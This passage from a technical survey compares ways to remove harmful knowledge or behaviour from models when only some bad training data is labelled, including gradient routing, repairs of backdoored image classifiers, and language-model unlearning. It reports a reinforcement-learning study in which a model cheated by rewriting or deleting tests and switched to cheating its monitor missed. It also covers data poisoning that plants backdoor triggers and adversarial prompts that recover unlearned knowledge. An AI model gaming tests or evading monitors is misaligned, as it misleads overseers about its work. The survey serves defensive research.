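|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Masking removed the most knowledge of biology. An ordinary model would have needed only 1% of the usual training computation to match the masked model's loss on biology, compared with 4% or 5% to match the filtered models. But masking also damaged knowledge of medicine, chemistry and the environment much more than the weak filter did. On general topics, its effect was equivalent to losing 5% to 6% of the training computation. The filtered models did better than an ordinary model on general topics because they trained on other articles in place of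 the biology that was removed.

Shilov and colleagues prefer to compare models at the same loss on other topics. At any such loss, masking leaves a model with less knowledge of biology than filtering does. The curves behind this comparison include filtered models partway through training, so in effect they show that a developer willing to accept a somewhat weaker model can remove more knowledge of biology by masking than by filtering and stopping early. They don't show how masking compares with the obvious alternative, a biology filter with a low threshold. The results were similar when the researchers removed military topics instead of biology.

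The experiment had no perfect-label baseline because nobody knew where all the biology in the training data was. The same classifier labeled the training data and selected the biology test articles, so a subfield that it always filed under medicine would have been missing from both the biology labels and the test.

In a relearning test, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned the models on equal amounts of biology and other text until the models predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model did.

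| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU (unlearning after training) | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 350 | 92 million |

Masking was about as durable as filtering and seven times as durable as RMU. Part of this durability could come from the masked model being weaker and learning everything more slowly. When the researchers compared it with less-trained filtered models that had a similar loss on general topics, the masked model still took about as many steps to relearn biology as the weakly filtered one. It recovered faster at first, though, which suggests to them that the deletion had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

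### Separate modules for separate subjects

A developer may want to give virology knowledge to a vetted laboratory and withhold it from everyone else. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends routing to several subjects at once with a method called GRAM, which adds a small module for each subject to every layer of the model. The developer can switch each module on or off after training.

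When the model trains on labeled virology text, it uses the shared parameters and the virology module. Training always updates the module but updates the shared parameters only some of the time. More frequent updates make the shared parameters better at everything, including the subjects to be removed. With children's stories, updating the shared parameters every time instead of never raised the *compute ratio* from 0.90 to 0.97 on general topics and from 0.69 to 0.89 on removed topics. A compute ratio of 0.69 means that the model does as well as an ordinary model does after 69% of its training.

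Most of the experiments used fully labeled data. Roland and colleagues trained models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters on general text, papers about virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, and code in Lisp, a less common programming language. They compared GRAM with filtering and with *LoRA* adapters, small sets of extra parameters that they trained on each subject after training the main model. All three methods gave similar results at every size. Larger models fell further behind ordinary models on the removed subjects, relative to the computation used. These runs did not test absorption, because the labels missed no harmful data.

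In one experiment, Roland and colleagues removed half the labels from the training data of 400-million-parameter models. For unlabeled text, GRAM switched on all the modules and updated the whole model.

| Method (half the labels missing) | Removed subjects | General text |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Filtering | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.85 | 0.99 |

GRAM removed much more harmful knowledge than the other two methods and reduced general ability only slightly. Even perfect filtering leaves these ratios well above zero, because predicting a virology paper depends heavily on knowing ordinary scientific English, so a ratio of 0.60 is better than it may look. LoRA probably did no better than filtering because its adapters had not yet been added when the main model trained on the unlabeled text, much as DEMix's harmful neurons were inactive on that text.

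This was a single test at one model size and one level of recall, with labels missing at random. The researchers had to shrink each module from 10% to 1.25% of an ordinary MLP's size to get good results. They attribute GRAM's advantage to absorption but did not test that explanation directly.

### When the labels miss a whole category

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, tested routing as a way to remove a behavior rather than a body of knowledge. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward, which may include cheating. The labels came from a monitor that flagged some kinds of cheating but never others.

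Researchers trained an existing model with 8 billion parameters to solve arithmetic puzzles by writing code. The model could cheat by rewriting the test so that anything passed, deleting one of the test's rules, or substituting an easier puzzle, but the monitor flagged only the first of these. When the researchers penalized flagged attempts, the model stopped using that trick and instead deleted the rule in about 26% of attempts. For routing, they added two sets of new neurons to the model, one of which could be removed later. Flagged attempts updated only the removable set, and other attempts updated both. With this method, the model cheated in up to 38% of attempts during training, but in almost none after the researchers deleted the removable neurons.

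This result is impressive, but it isn't evidence of absorption, because there was little missed data to absorb. The undetected kinds of cheating never became common during training, presumably because the model was already earning its reward with the detected kind. In pretraining, developers can't count on the model's behavior to keep missed data rare, because the harmful documents are in the corpus whatever the model does.

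Experiments with a 135-million-parameter model are more relevant. In one, the model earned extra reward for adding "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed" to its answers, and a monitor flagged the first three words but not "indeed". In some of the six toy tasks, undetected cheating continued throughout training, and deleting the removable neurons still got rid of most of it. However, the researchers also penalized flagged cheating during a small part of training.

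Ward and colleagues also fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on records of coding work. Half of the records contained cheating, and a random 20% of the cheating was labeled. When told to cheat, the routed model cheated on none of 99 tasks, while the original model and a model trained with all the cheating filtered out each cheated on about 30%. Without that instruction, most methods produced too little cheating for the test to distinguish them. Each method had only one training run.

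Ward and colleagues distinguish two effects that Cloud and colleagues had combined. The removable neurons may already predict the harmful examples that the labels missed, which makes every update smaller, or they may take a larger share of each update. Ward and colleagues use "absorption" only for the second effect, and they call their evidence for it weak. In exploratory tests, gradient sizes did not separate the removable neurons from the rest as clearly as Shilov and colleagues had found.

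They also state that routing should fail when what the model learns from the detected examples doesn't carry over to the undetected ones. Adding "indeed" is much like adding "actually", but dangerous knowledge often won't carry over so easily. If the labels cover scientific papers but no lecture transcripts, the removable parameters may absorb the vocabulary and background that both share. But nothing in the labeled papers helps the model predict a technique described only in the transcripts. In the calculation above, recall for that technique is zero, so half of it ends up in the kept parameters. The true share could be larger, since a real model has far more kept parameters than removable ones.

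### Routing or filtering?

In *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Nardo (2025) argues that a capable model trained on imperfectly filtered data will learn dangerous facts whenever they help it predict the data that remains. With routing, the model can use the facts stored in the designated parameters, so it doesn't need to store them elsewhere too, provided that the designated part is large enough. From the graphs of Cloud and colleagues, Nardo estimates that routing raised the loss on woodland stories by about 0.5 when half of them were labeled, compared with about 0.3 for filtering. With 25% labeled, Nardo's estimates are about 0.25 for routing and 0.15 for filtering.

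Nardo's other main argument is that a single routed model can provide access to any combination of dangerous subjects, while a developer who filters needs a separate training run for each combination. With four subjects, that means 16 runs. The drawback of routing is that the developer first has to build a model that contains all the dangerous knowledge, and then keep it from being stolen.

A commenter on Nardo's post expected the harmful knowledge to spread into earlier layers as gradients flow back through the designated parameters. Selective Gradient Masking prevents this for labeled text by zeroing the gradients of the kept parameters in every layer. Unlabeled text can still change those parameters, so the objection remains partly valid.

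Sanderson replied that the leading companies will probably choose by performance, where routing does worse. Sanderson thinks routing's real advantage is that it is feasible more often, because labeling part of the harmful data is much easier than filtering out nearly all of it. Later work reduced routing's penalty but did not eliminate it. A penalty of 5% to 6% is a lot in a very expensive training run, and O'Brien and colleagues' filter needed less than 1% of the training computation. Routing also needs a classifier to supply its labels, and that expense adds to the penalty. The researchers who introduced the method warned in a post, also called *Gradient Routing*, that the careful tuning it required might be too expensive for larger models.

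A developer can't easily combine the benefits of filtering and routing by deleting the labeled documents and routing the rest. Training on the labeled documents causes the removable parameters to absorb knowledge from harmful documents that weren't labeled. Deleting most of the labeled documents would weaken this effect, but keeping them means training the model on texts that a filter would discard.

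The evidence for routing with missing labels is also limited in scale. The pretraining studies used models with 28 million to 700 million parameters, and the larger tests by Ward and colleagues concerned cheating. Most of the pretraining studies used harmless stand-ins, often far more common in the data than dangerous knowledge would be, and measured success by loss on text instead of by what the models could do. Anthropic, which collaborated on GRAM, says it has not applied the method to any Claude model or tested it at the scale of its leading ones. It also warns that some dangerous capabilities may be so closely tied to general knowledge that neither routing nor filtering can separate them cleanly.

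For a developer whose labels come from a classifier, the most important limitation is the use of random labeling errors. When Spanish stories are hidden at random, the labeled stories contain nearly all the words and grammar of the missed ones, so the removable parameters learn most of what is in the missed stories anyway. The Wikipedia experiment had more natural errors, but its test articles came from the same classifier as its labels. Roland and colleagues list label errors that depend on the data among their top questions for future study. One way to study them would be to label the stories on all but a few topics and measure how much knowledge of the unlabeled topics remains in the model after the deletion.

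## Can a trained image model be corrected when only some bad examples are known?

Developers have to plan gradient routing before training starts. If they discover the bad data only afterwards, they have to repair the trained model. Researchers first studied how to do this with partial labels in image classifiers. In some of their experiments, finding 10% of the bad images was enough to remove nearly all of the bad data's effect. However, methods that worked on one kind of bad data often failed on another. Removing dangerous knowledge also differs from correcting an image classifier because there is no right answer to restore.

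### Testing a repair

Goel and colleagues set up their test of corrective unlearning by manipulating some training images and revealing only some of these to the repair method. Every image already has a class label, such as "cat", so they call the manipulated images that the developer knows about *identified* instead of labeled. The identified fraction, α, is the label recall:

α = (identified manipulated images) / (all manipulated images)

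They score the repaired model on new images. *Corrected accuracy* is the share of images of the affected kind that the model classifies correctly, and *retained accuracy* is the share of all other images that it classifies correctly. The target for both is the perfect-label baseline. One way to compare methods is by how high α must be before corrected accuracy reaches, say, 90% of that baseline.

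Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each contain 50,000 small training photographs, sorted into 10 and 100 classes respectively. In the *poisoning* test, Goel and colleagues added a white patch covering 0.3% of the pixels to the bottom right corner of 500 images and changed the label of each to the first class, which is "airplane" in CIFAR-10. A model trained on these images learns to classify anything with the white patch as an airplane. In the *interclass confusion* test, they swapped the labels of half the images in each of two similar classes, which were cats and dogs in CIFAR-10 and maple and oak trees in CIFAR-100.

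### When retraining fails

When α is below 1, a model retrained without the identified images still learns from the missed ones. In the poisoning test, retraining did not help until the developer had identified at least 80% of the poisoned images. When 70% were identified, the 150 that remained among almost 50,000 training images were enough for the new model to learn the trigger. Similarly, about 250 poisoned documents were enough to create backdoors in language models, whatever the size of the corpus.

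With swapped classes, retraining improved steadily as recall rose. As recall falls, the same method can therefore get worse gradually with one kind of bad data and abruptly with another.

Several methods that need less compute had the same problem with poison, because they also train on the remaining images. One continues training the model without the identified images. Another, called SCRUB, alternates between pushing the model away from its old answers on the identified images and training it on the rest.

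SCRUB did much better on PCam, a set of medical scans that a model sorts by whether they show tumor tissue. PCam has only two classes, so a model that moves away from the wrong answer ends up at the right one. Retraining still did poorly on PCam until the developer had identified most of the poisoned scans.

Retraining can work if the developer first finds most of the unlabeled bad images, as some attribution methods do. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) tested this on CIFAR-10 with 45 known poisoned images and 405 hidden among the rest. The test assumed that the developer knew roughly how many images were poisoned. A detector flagged 675 images, including 97.4% of the hidden poisoned ones, but about four in ten of the flagged images were clean. After the model was retrained without the flagged images, the trigger worked on only 1% of test images.

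The trigger's removal was also more than superficial. Briefly training the model further on data that included the known poisoned images brought the trigger's success rate back to 23%, compared with 29% for a model never exposed to the poison. So the problem with retraining is that too many bad images go undetected, and better detection can solve it when those images share an obvious feature.

### Weakening the parameters responsible

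Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) avoids the missed images by doing no further training at all. It estimates how sensitive the model's loss is to each parameter, first on the identified images and then on the whole training set. Call these two importances F_id and F_all. If F_id is more than a chosen number of times F_all, the method multiplies the parameter by

β = min(λ · F_all / F_id, 1)

where λ controls the strength of the effect. With λ set to 1, a parameter that is 800 times as important for the identified images as for the training set in general shrinks to 1/800 of its value.

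The missed poisoned images remain in the training set and could in principle protect the trigger by raising F_all. But F_all is an average over the whole set, and at 10% recall the 450 missed images are only 0.9% of it, so they have little effect.

In tests by Goel and colleagues, SSD removed the poison even when the developer had identified only 10% of the poisoned images. It also lowered accuracy on other images, by 8.9 percentage points from 90.5% on CIFAR-10 and by 3.3 points on CIFAR-100. When class labels had been swapped, SSD never improved on the untreated model, even when the developer had identified every manipulated image.

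Goel and colleagues suspected that poisoning affects fewer parameters than swapping classes does. A few parameters could store the link between a white patch and the answer "airplane", because that link is unrelated to recognizing airplanes. Confusion between cats and dogs could involve many parameters that the model also needs for telling animals apart. To check this, they compared the ratio F_id / F_all across all parameters. With poisoning, a few parameters had ratios of around 800, while with swapped classes, none reached 200. This supports their explanation, although they compared only these two manipulations.

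### Knowing when to stop

SSD did some of its damage because it is hard to know how strongly to apply it. *Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) points out that about a tenth of the poisoned CIFAR-10 images show real airplanes, so "airplane" is the right answer for them. A developer can therefore change the model's answer on every identified image only by damaging the model.

Accuracy on the rest of the training data is also misleading, because it falls when the repair works. The missed poisoned images still have the wrong class label, and a repaired model no longer predicts that label. A developer could easily mistake this drop for damage and stop the repair too early.

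Potion, their improved version of SSD, weakens parameters in small steps. It stops when the number of identified images that get the poisoned answer has fallen by 80%. Its estimates of parameter importance also have fewer extreme values, so it is less likely to weaken a parameter by mistake.

Schoepf and colleagues tested Potion on both CIFAR datasets with 100 to 1,000 poisoned images, of which 10% to 100% were labeled as poisoned. The first column of the table shows average accuracy on images with the trigger, as a percentage of the perfect-label baseline's accuracy.

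| Method | Poison corrected | Change in accuracy on other images |
|---|---|---|
| Potion | 93.7% | −1.4 points |
| SSD | 83.4% | −5.7 points |
| Retraining without the identified images | 40.7% | 0.0 points |
| No repair | 18.2% | – |

Even when the developer had identified only one poisoned image, Potion corrected 68% of the poison on average, though results varied a lot, while SSD corrected none.

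Triggers that blend into the picture were harder to remove. With a different type of network, Potion corrected 97% of the poison when the trigger was a white patch but 81% when it was a faint wave pattern across the whole image. Schoepf and colleagues think a pattern is harder to unlearn if it is mixed with the rest of the image.

Potion also broke down when there was a lot of poison. In *Subtract the Corruption*, Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025) poisoned 2% to 20% of the training data and scored each repaired model from 0 to 100 on a combined measure of accuracy and resistance to the trigger. Potion averaged 54.5 because it badly damaged several models. Their own method, CUTS, averaged 90.3.

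CUTS needs no identified training images, but the developer has to know what kind of manipulation to expect. The developer adds the suspected trigger to some other images and fine-tunes the model on them, which makes the model even more vulnerable. The resulting change in the parameters shows roughly which direction leads towards the bad behavior. The developer then moves the original model's parameters in the opposite direction.

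This was less effective against wrong labels, where the manipulated images share no visible feature. In networks trained from scratch, CUTS recovered about 35% of the accuracy lost to the wrong labels.

### Why some bad data comes back

Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* that two properties of the bad data determine which repair methods work. The first is label recall, the share of bad examples that are known, which they call the discovery rate. The second is *statistical regularity*, or how much the bad examples resemble one another. One way to measure regularity is to train models on some of the bad examples and see how often they give the same wrong answers on the others.

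Images with random wrong labels have low regularity, because one frog mislabeled as a truck doesn't help predict the next frog's label. Swapped classes have medium regularity. A trigger has high regularity, because every poisoned image has the same patch and the same wrong label.

Suppose 1,000 images are bad, and the developer finds 600 of them and retrains without them. If the labels were wrong at random, the new model may memorize the 400 remaining mistakes, but it should not repeat the other 600. Finding one more bad image prevents about one more mistake. If the bad images instead contain a trigger patch, the remaining 400 teach the model to associate the patch with the wrong label. It will then mislabel the 600 removed images and any new image with the patch. Removing poisoned images therefore achieves almost nothing until very few are left.

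High regularity also helps, because a method that removes the rule from the identified images should also remove it from the missed ones. Potion depends on this, which is why a single image could be enough. With random wrong labels, the identified images don't help the developer correct the others.

Random mistakes are easier to prevent during training. *Example-tied dropout* gives each training image its own small set of units in the network, in addition to the units that all images share. The model tends to store an image's peculiarities in that image's own units, which the developer switches off after training. This removes many random mistakes without the developer having to identify them. It does little against a trigger, because the model learns a trigger in the shared units, like any other general pattern.

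### Redirection for Erasing Memory

REM combines these ideas to repair an ordinary trained model. It resembles gradient routing, except that the developer adds the removable parameters after training.

1. **Expand.** The developer adds new units with random parameters to the network.
2. **Remove.** The developer raises the loss of the original part of the network on the identified images, using a method called *negative preference optimization* (NPO). NPO measures the loss relative to the original model's, which makes it less likely to ruin the model than simply raising the loss. This step uses no other images, so it can't bring the bad behavior back, but it does reduce general accuracy.
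3. **Repair and redirect.** The developer trains the expanded network on all the data, including the bad images. Every image uses the whole original network and a random fifth of the new units. All the identified images share the same fifth, which becomes a channel for the bad behavior. Meanwhile, the developer keeps raising the original part's loss on the identified images, so that the behavior doesn't return there.
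4. **Drop.** The developer deletes the new units.

The third step restores general accuracy and inevitably includes the missed bad images. The model is meant to handle these with the channel too, since it has already learned the bad behavior there. But each missed image activates its own random fifth of the new units, which on average includes only a fifth of the channel's units. Schoepf and colleagues also tried an ideal version that sends all the bad images through the channel, which requires perfect labels. The ordinary version performed nearly as well, and they suggest that assigning the units better could close the gap.

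In one test with a trigger and 50% recall, the original part of the network at first gave the wrong answer on 99% of the poisoned images. After five passes through the data, this fell to about 10%, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes. The original part and the channel together still gave the wrong answers, so the behavior had moved into the channel as intended.

The main comparison used CIFAR-10 with 1,000 bad images, all three kinds of manipulation and ten levels of recall from 10% to 100%. The combined score is the share of bad images the model now classifies correctly, multiplied by its accuracy on clean test images. The table shows averages over all tests.

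| Method | Bad images corrected | Accuracy on clean images | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| REM | 81.2% | 90.5% | 73.4 |
| NPO | 64.8% | 87.6% | 56.4 |
| Simply raising the loss | 64.0% | 87.0% | 55.5 |
| Retraining without the identified images | 53.6% | 90.5% | 48.5 |
| SCRUB | 47.1% | 90.7% | 42.7 |
| Potion | 49.4% | 53.1% | 36.2 |
| No repair | 35.3% | 89.9% | 31.7 |

Potion, the best of these earlier methods against triggers, scored barely higher than no repair. On random mistakes and swapped classes, it kept weakening parameters without finding a small group responsible, and ruined the model. Using it would be a considerable risk for a developer who doesn't know what kind of bad data the training set contains.

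Example-tied dropout narrowed the gap between methods. On models trained with it, NPO scored 67.1 and REM scored 73.2, which is about what REM scored without dropout. A developer would have to choose it before knowing that anything was wrong, and it lowered accuracy on clean images by about two points.

The evidence for redirection itself is weaker than the overall scores suggest. Schoepf and colleagues also tested a version that still raised the loss on the identified images and repaired the model on the unidentified ones, but didn't redirect anything. It scored 69.8, so on average redirection accounts for fewer than 4 of the 17 points by which REM beat NPO. Redirection may matter more when recall is low and the bad data are regular.

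REM also scored highest with another type of network on photographs of house numbers, at 73.3, compared with 67.1 for simply raising the loss and 56.4 for retraining. REM takes about 11% of the computation of the original training run and needs access to all the training data. The CIFAR-10 networks in the table were half the usual size. In full-size networks, which memorize more wrong labels, REM's score fell to 59.7 and NPO's to 47.2.

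### Using connections between examples

In some datasets, links between examples give direct clues about which ones the bad examples have affected. A *graph neural network* classifies linked items, such as scientific papers that cite each other. It bases each item's class partly on the items linked to it, so a bad item also distorts how the model classifies its neighbors.

In *A Cognac Shot To Forget Bad Memories*, Kolipaka, Sinha and colleagues (2024) use these links to repair the model. Their method, Cognac, reverses the features of each identified item and checks which neighbors' predictions change the most. It then adjusts the model to make its internal representations of those neighbors less like those of the bad items and more like those of their other neighbors. Cognac alternates this step with one that raises the loss on the identified items' wrong labels and lowers it on the rest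 of the data.

They tested Cognac on ten datasets by adding false links between two classes or swapping labels between them. With only 5% of the manipulated items identified, Cognac recovered most of the lost accuracy and generally beat retraining. On the largest dataset, with about 170,000 papers, its accuracy on the affected classes was more than 10 points higher than retraining's. Most earlier methods for graphs failed even when every manipulated item was identified.

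Cognac sometimes reduced accuracy on classes the bad data had not affected. In one dataset linking computer scientists who wrote papers together, it raised accuracy on the two affected classes from 44% to 79%, compared with 90% for a model trained on correct data. Accuracy on the other classes fell from 90% to 82%.

Kolipaka and colleagues also tried 100 settings for each case and chose the best by its accuracy on held-out items, including items from the affected classes. To do the same, a developer would need correctly labeled examples from the affected classes. Cognac also assumes that linked items tend to belong to the same class. Web pages on related subjects often link to each other, so a text corpus might have a similar structure, but most language models don't use such links to make predictions.

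### From wrong labels to dangerous knowledge

When a repair breaks the link between a white patch and "airplane", the model can still use what it learned about ships and frogs from thousands of correct images. Its accuracy on the affected images rises, so the developer can see that the repair worked. But dangerous knowledge is usually true, so a model that stops giving a correct statement about a pathogen has no better answer to replace it with, only false or meaningless ones. Corrected accuracy therefore can't measure whether a repair has removed the knowledge, which is what the developer wants.

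In the image experiments, training on the remaining clean images helps to repair the model because they contradict the manipulation. Ordinary biology texts instead support dangerous biology, so further training on them may help a model recover what the developer removed, as ordinary games did in Marosi and Antal's chess experiments.

Dangerous knowledge is probably also harder to isolate than a trigger, because a model may use much the same understanding of viruses to answer questions about vaccines and about weapons. In that respect, removing dangerous knowledge is more like correcting a model trained with two classes swapped, such as cats and dogs, than like removing a white-patch trigger. SSD and Potion both did badly on swapped classes.

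Regularity is still a useful idea for text. A procedure that only one document describes is like a random wrong label, because unlearning other documents is unlikely to remove it. General competence in virology is more regular, so unlearning the labeled documents could also weaken what the model learned from the missed ones. Unlike a trigger, though, this competence is too broad for a few missed documents to restore.

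Almost all of the image experiments gave the repair method a random sample of the bad examples, which most developers can't expect to have. One test of Potion hints at what happens without such a sample. Schoepf and colleagues put the white patch in a random corner of each image instead of always in the same one. With at least 10% of the poisoned images identified, Potion raised the share of poison corrected from 56% to 98%. With only one image identified, which shows the patch in just one of the four corners, it had no effect.

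## Does unlearning in language models need all the harmful text?

Developers need only a few dozen labeled documents to make a language model do badly on tests of harmful knowledge. But the model usually still holds the knowledge, and further training can make it accessible again. Training a new model on the unlearned model's outputs makes the removal harder to reverse, but the new model also learns whatever the unlearning failed to suppress.

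### How the methods use labeled text

Most unlearning methods fine-tune the model to minimize the sum of two losses:

ℓ_forget(labeled harmful set) + λ · ℓ_retain(retain data)

The setting λ controls how strongly training protects other abilities. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

The simple method of raising the loss on harmful text is called *gradient ascent*. If p(x) is the probability that the model gives to a harmful text x, then

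ℓ_forget = E[log p(x)]

Minimizing this makes the text less and less probable, without limit. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) used a version with a retain loss to remove Korean from a small model. The loss on Korean text rose from 3.5 to over 30 nats. A model that gave every token the same probability would have had a loss of about 12, so this model was confidently predicting the wrong tokens.

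Negative preference optimization (NPO), which REM applies to image models, compares p(x) with the probability p₀(x) that the original model gave to the same text:

ℓ_forget = −(2/β) · E[log σ(−β · log r)], with r = p(x)/p₀(x)

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), and β is a setting. Differentiating this loss gives the same update as gradient ascent, multiplied by

w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

Both r and w start at 1. When β is 1, w falls to 0.18 once the text is a tenth as probable as it was at the start. NPO therefore stops lowering a text's probability once it has fallen far enough, so the method is less likely to ruin the model.

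*Representation Misdirection for Unlearning* (RMU) changes the model's activations instead of its predictions. If M(x) stands for the activations at a chosen layer and M₀(x) for those of the original model, the two losses are

ℓ_forget = E‖M(x) − c · u‖²

ℓ_retain = E‖M(x) − M₀(x)‖²

The vector u is random, and c sets its length. Training pushes the activations for all harmful text towards the same meaningless vector, so later layers receive little useful information. The activations for retain data stay as they were.

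None of these losses includes harmful text outside the labeled set. The labeled texts may not come from the training data, and *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) describes them as an approximation of the subject to remove. The usual RMU setup for WMDP-Bio, the questions related to biological weapons, trains on 600 articles. If 1% of a corpus of 410 million documents were harmful, 600 articles would be about 0.015% of the harmful ones. Unlearning can work only if its effect spreads far beyond the labeled examples.

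### Unlearning with 30 articles

Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* that even 600 articles are more than these methods need. A *coreset* is a small part of a dataset that works about as well as the whole. They applied unlearning to a 7-billion-parameter model using random subsets of the articles, then tested it on WMDP-Bio and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A model that guesses would score about 25% on either test.

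| Articles used | RMU: WMDP-Bio | RMU: MMLU | NPO: WMDP-Bio | NPO: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 64.7% | 58.5% | 64.7% | 58.5% |
| 30 (5%) | 28.0% | 56.7% | 27.5% | 54.1% |
| 60 (10%) | 27.6% | 56.7% | 25.5% | 50.7% |
| 600 (100%) | 30.5% | 57.5% | 25.9% | 52.2% |

Thirty randomly chosen articles worked about as well as 600. Three selection methods that were more elaborate than random choice brought little or no improvement. RMU worked even with six articles.

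The smaller sets required fewer labels but about as much computation. Pal and colleagues trained on 30 articles for 20 passes and on six articles for 100, so the model processed about as much text as in one pass over all 600. The effect disappeared with only one pass over a small subset.

The results were less consistent when the goal was to stop a model from reciting particular news articles. NPO with the full set of articles cut a measure of word-for-word recall from 58 to 0. Using a random tenth of the set cut it to 21, and using a random twentieth cut it to 7. The runs with subsets also involved about a twentieth as much training, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the missing articles.

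To explain the coreset effect, Pal and colleagues had another language model pick out keywords related to biology, chemistry and disease from the articles. Running unlearning on those keywords alone, in their original order, achieved most, but not all, of the effect of using the complete articles. A random 5% of the articles also contained about 14% of all the keywords, because the same terms recur.

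### Robust removal or shallow suppression?

The coreset effect could mean that unlearning works well even when only a small share of the harmful text is labeled. A model may use the same internal features for everything it knows about viruses. In that case, using 30 articles to disrupt those features would also disable what the model learned from thousands of unlabeled ones.

But the model may only have learned to produce nonsense whenever a prompt contains biological terms. It would then do the same for unlabeled documents, since they contain the same terms, while the knowledge stayed in its parameters. Multiple-choice questions full of those terms can't distinguish this suppression from real removal.

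Several of Pal and colleagues' results fit the suppression explanation better. When they gave the unlearned models the start of a harmful article to complete, the models produced strings of symbols and disconnected words. Adversarial prompts found by an automated search raised WMDP-Bio accuracy from 31% to 52% in the model unlearned with all the articles, and from 28% to 49% in the one unlearned with 30. The prompts restored more than half of the lost accuracy in both models. Unlearning with 30 articles therefore worked as well as unlearning with all of them, but neither removed the knowledge.

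Pal and colleagues also fine-tuned NPO-unlearned models on up to 600 school mathematics problems or news items, and some of the harmful knowledge returned. In some cases it returned faster and more fully after unlearning with a small set. A developer with few labels may therefore get the same test score but a model that regains harmful knowledge more easily.

They suspect that the benchmarks are too easy because the articles in them overlap so much. They would expect the coreset effect to be much weaker if each article taught something unrelated. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) found that emphasizing keywords in the prompt often brought back unlearned knowledge. Where it didn't, unlearning had done widespread damage to the model.

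### Retraining on some of the facts

Deeb and Roger (2024) had earlier tested more directly whether unlearning removes knowledge. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, they made a model unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on four fifths of them and tested it on the rest. They chose facts that don't help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events, so if the model got the remaining facts right, it must have kept them all along.

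Deeb and Roger tested gradient difference (gradient ascent with a retain loss), RMU and training on wrong answers, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model. The facts came from three sets of questions, on historical dates, general knowledge and the WMDP subjects. They retrained the unlearned model on 628 facts and tested it on another 157, then compared it with the original model given the same retraining. For facts learned in pretraining, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the original model's accuracy. Guessing raises this percentage, since a model that knew nothing would still get about a quarter of the questions right, but the scores were close to those before unlearning.

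Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on other material fell to 25%, but retraining still recovered most of the historical dates.

Some unlearning methods worked better on facts the model had learned only in fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger taught a model invented birthdays and then tried to make it forget them. After gradient difference or training on wrong answers, retraining recovered less than 35% of the accuracy, which is not far above guessing. RMU again failed to remove the facts. Tests that first teach a model invented facts can therefore overstate how thoroughly unlearning would remove knowledge from pretraining.

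This experiment is nearly the reverse of the coreset effect. Unlearning a few documents suppresses knowledge from many others, and retraining on some facts revives others that were absent from the retraining data. Both are easy to explain if the model has learned a general tendency not to use certain knowledge, which a little training can add or remove. The experiment can't prove that knowledge is gone, because each fact might be hidden in a different place in the model. It also doesn't apply to skills such as programming, which don't divide into independent facts.

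Deeb and Roger also compared different kinds of text for unlearning. RMU did better than gradient difference when the texts covered the test's subject but did not necessarily contain the tested facts. Gradient difference did best when the unlearning examples had the same content and format as the test questions. RMU may therefore be the better choice for a developer with few labels, although its effect was no more permanent.

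### When the labeled set has gaps and errors

In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that unlearning facts about individual people did not spread to unlabeled facts. They used a model that had learned facts about 200 invented authors. For 20 of these, they applied gradient ascent to half of the facts the model knew and left out the other half. The table shows the average probability the model gave to the words of the right answers.

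| Facts | Before | After 60 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled | 0.995 | 0.31 |
| Unlabeled, same authors | 0.996 | 0.62 |
| Other authors | 0.995 | 0.66 |

The unlabeled facts faded hardly more than facts about completely different authors, so most of their decline was general damage. To explain this, Kim and colleagues approximate the change in loss on any set of examples D after one small step as

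ΔL(D) ≈ η · ⟨g_F, g_D⟩

where η is the step size, g_F is the gradient on the labeled facts and g_D is the gradient on D. Unlearning spreads to D only as far as the two gradients point the same way. The gradient on the labeled facts overlapped no more with the gradient on unlabeled facts about the same authors than with the gradient on facts about strangers.

These results are compatible with the coreset effect because they involve a different kind of knowledge. An author's birthplace and the title of their second novel have little in common except the author's name, while articles on viruses share vocabulary and concepts. Most dangerous knowledge probably falls between these two cases.

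Unlearning may also depend on how the model organizes a subject. In *Decoupling the Class Label and the Target Concept in Machine Unlearning*, Zhu, Han and colleagues (2024) tried to make image classifiers forget people using only labeled pictures of boys and girls. With gradient ascent, forgetting spread better to other pictures of people when the classifier had been trained to treat "people" as one class than when it had been trained to distinguish boys, girls and other kinds of people.

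Kim and colleagues also tested a labeled set that was too broad by adding facts the model had never learned about the 20 authors. The labeled facts that it did know ended at 0.29, almost the same as before, but facts about other authors fell to 0.41 instead of 0.66. A developer who tries to make up for low recall by labeling everything vaguely related could do much more damage to the model's other knowledge while removing little more of the harmful knowledge.

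Gaps within documents seem to matter less than missing facts. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, hid random words in every labeled WMDP article. Unlearning worked about as well until they hid more than 30% of the words. With 30% hidden, RMU lowered WMDP accuracy from 63.9% to 33.8%, compared with 32.3% using complete articles and 31.4% using articles paraphrased by a language model.

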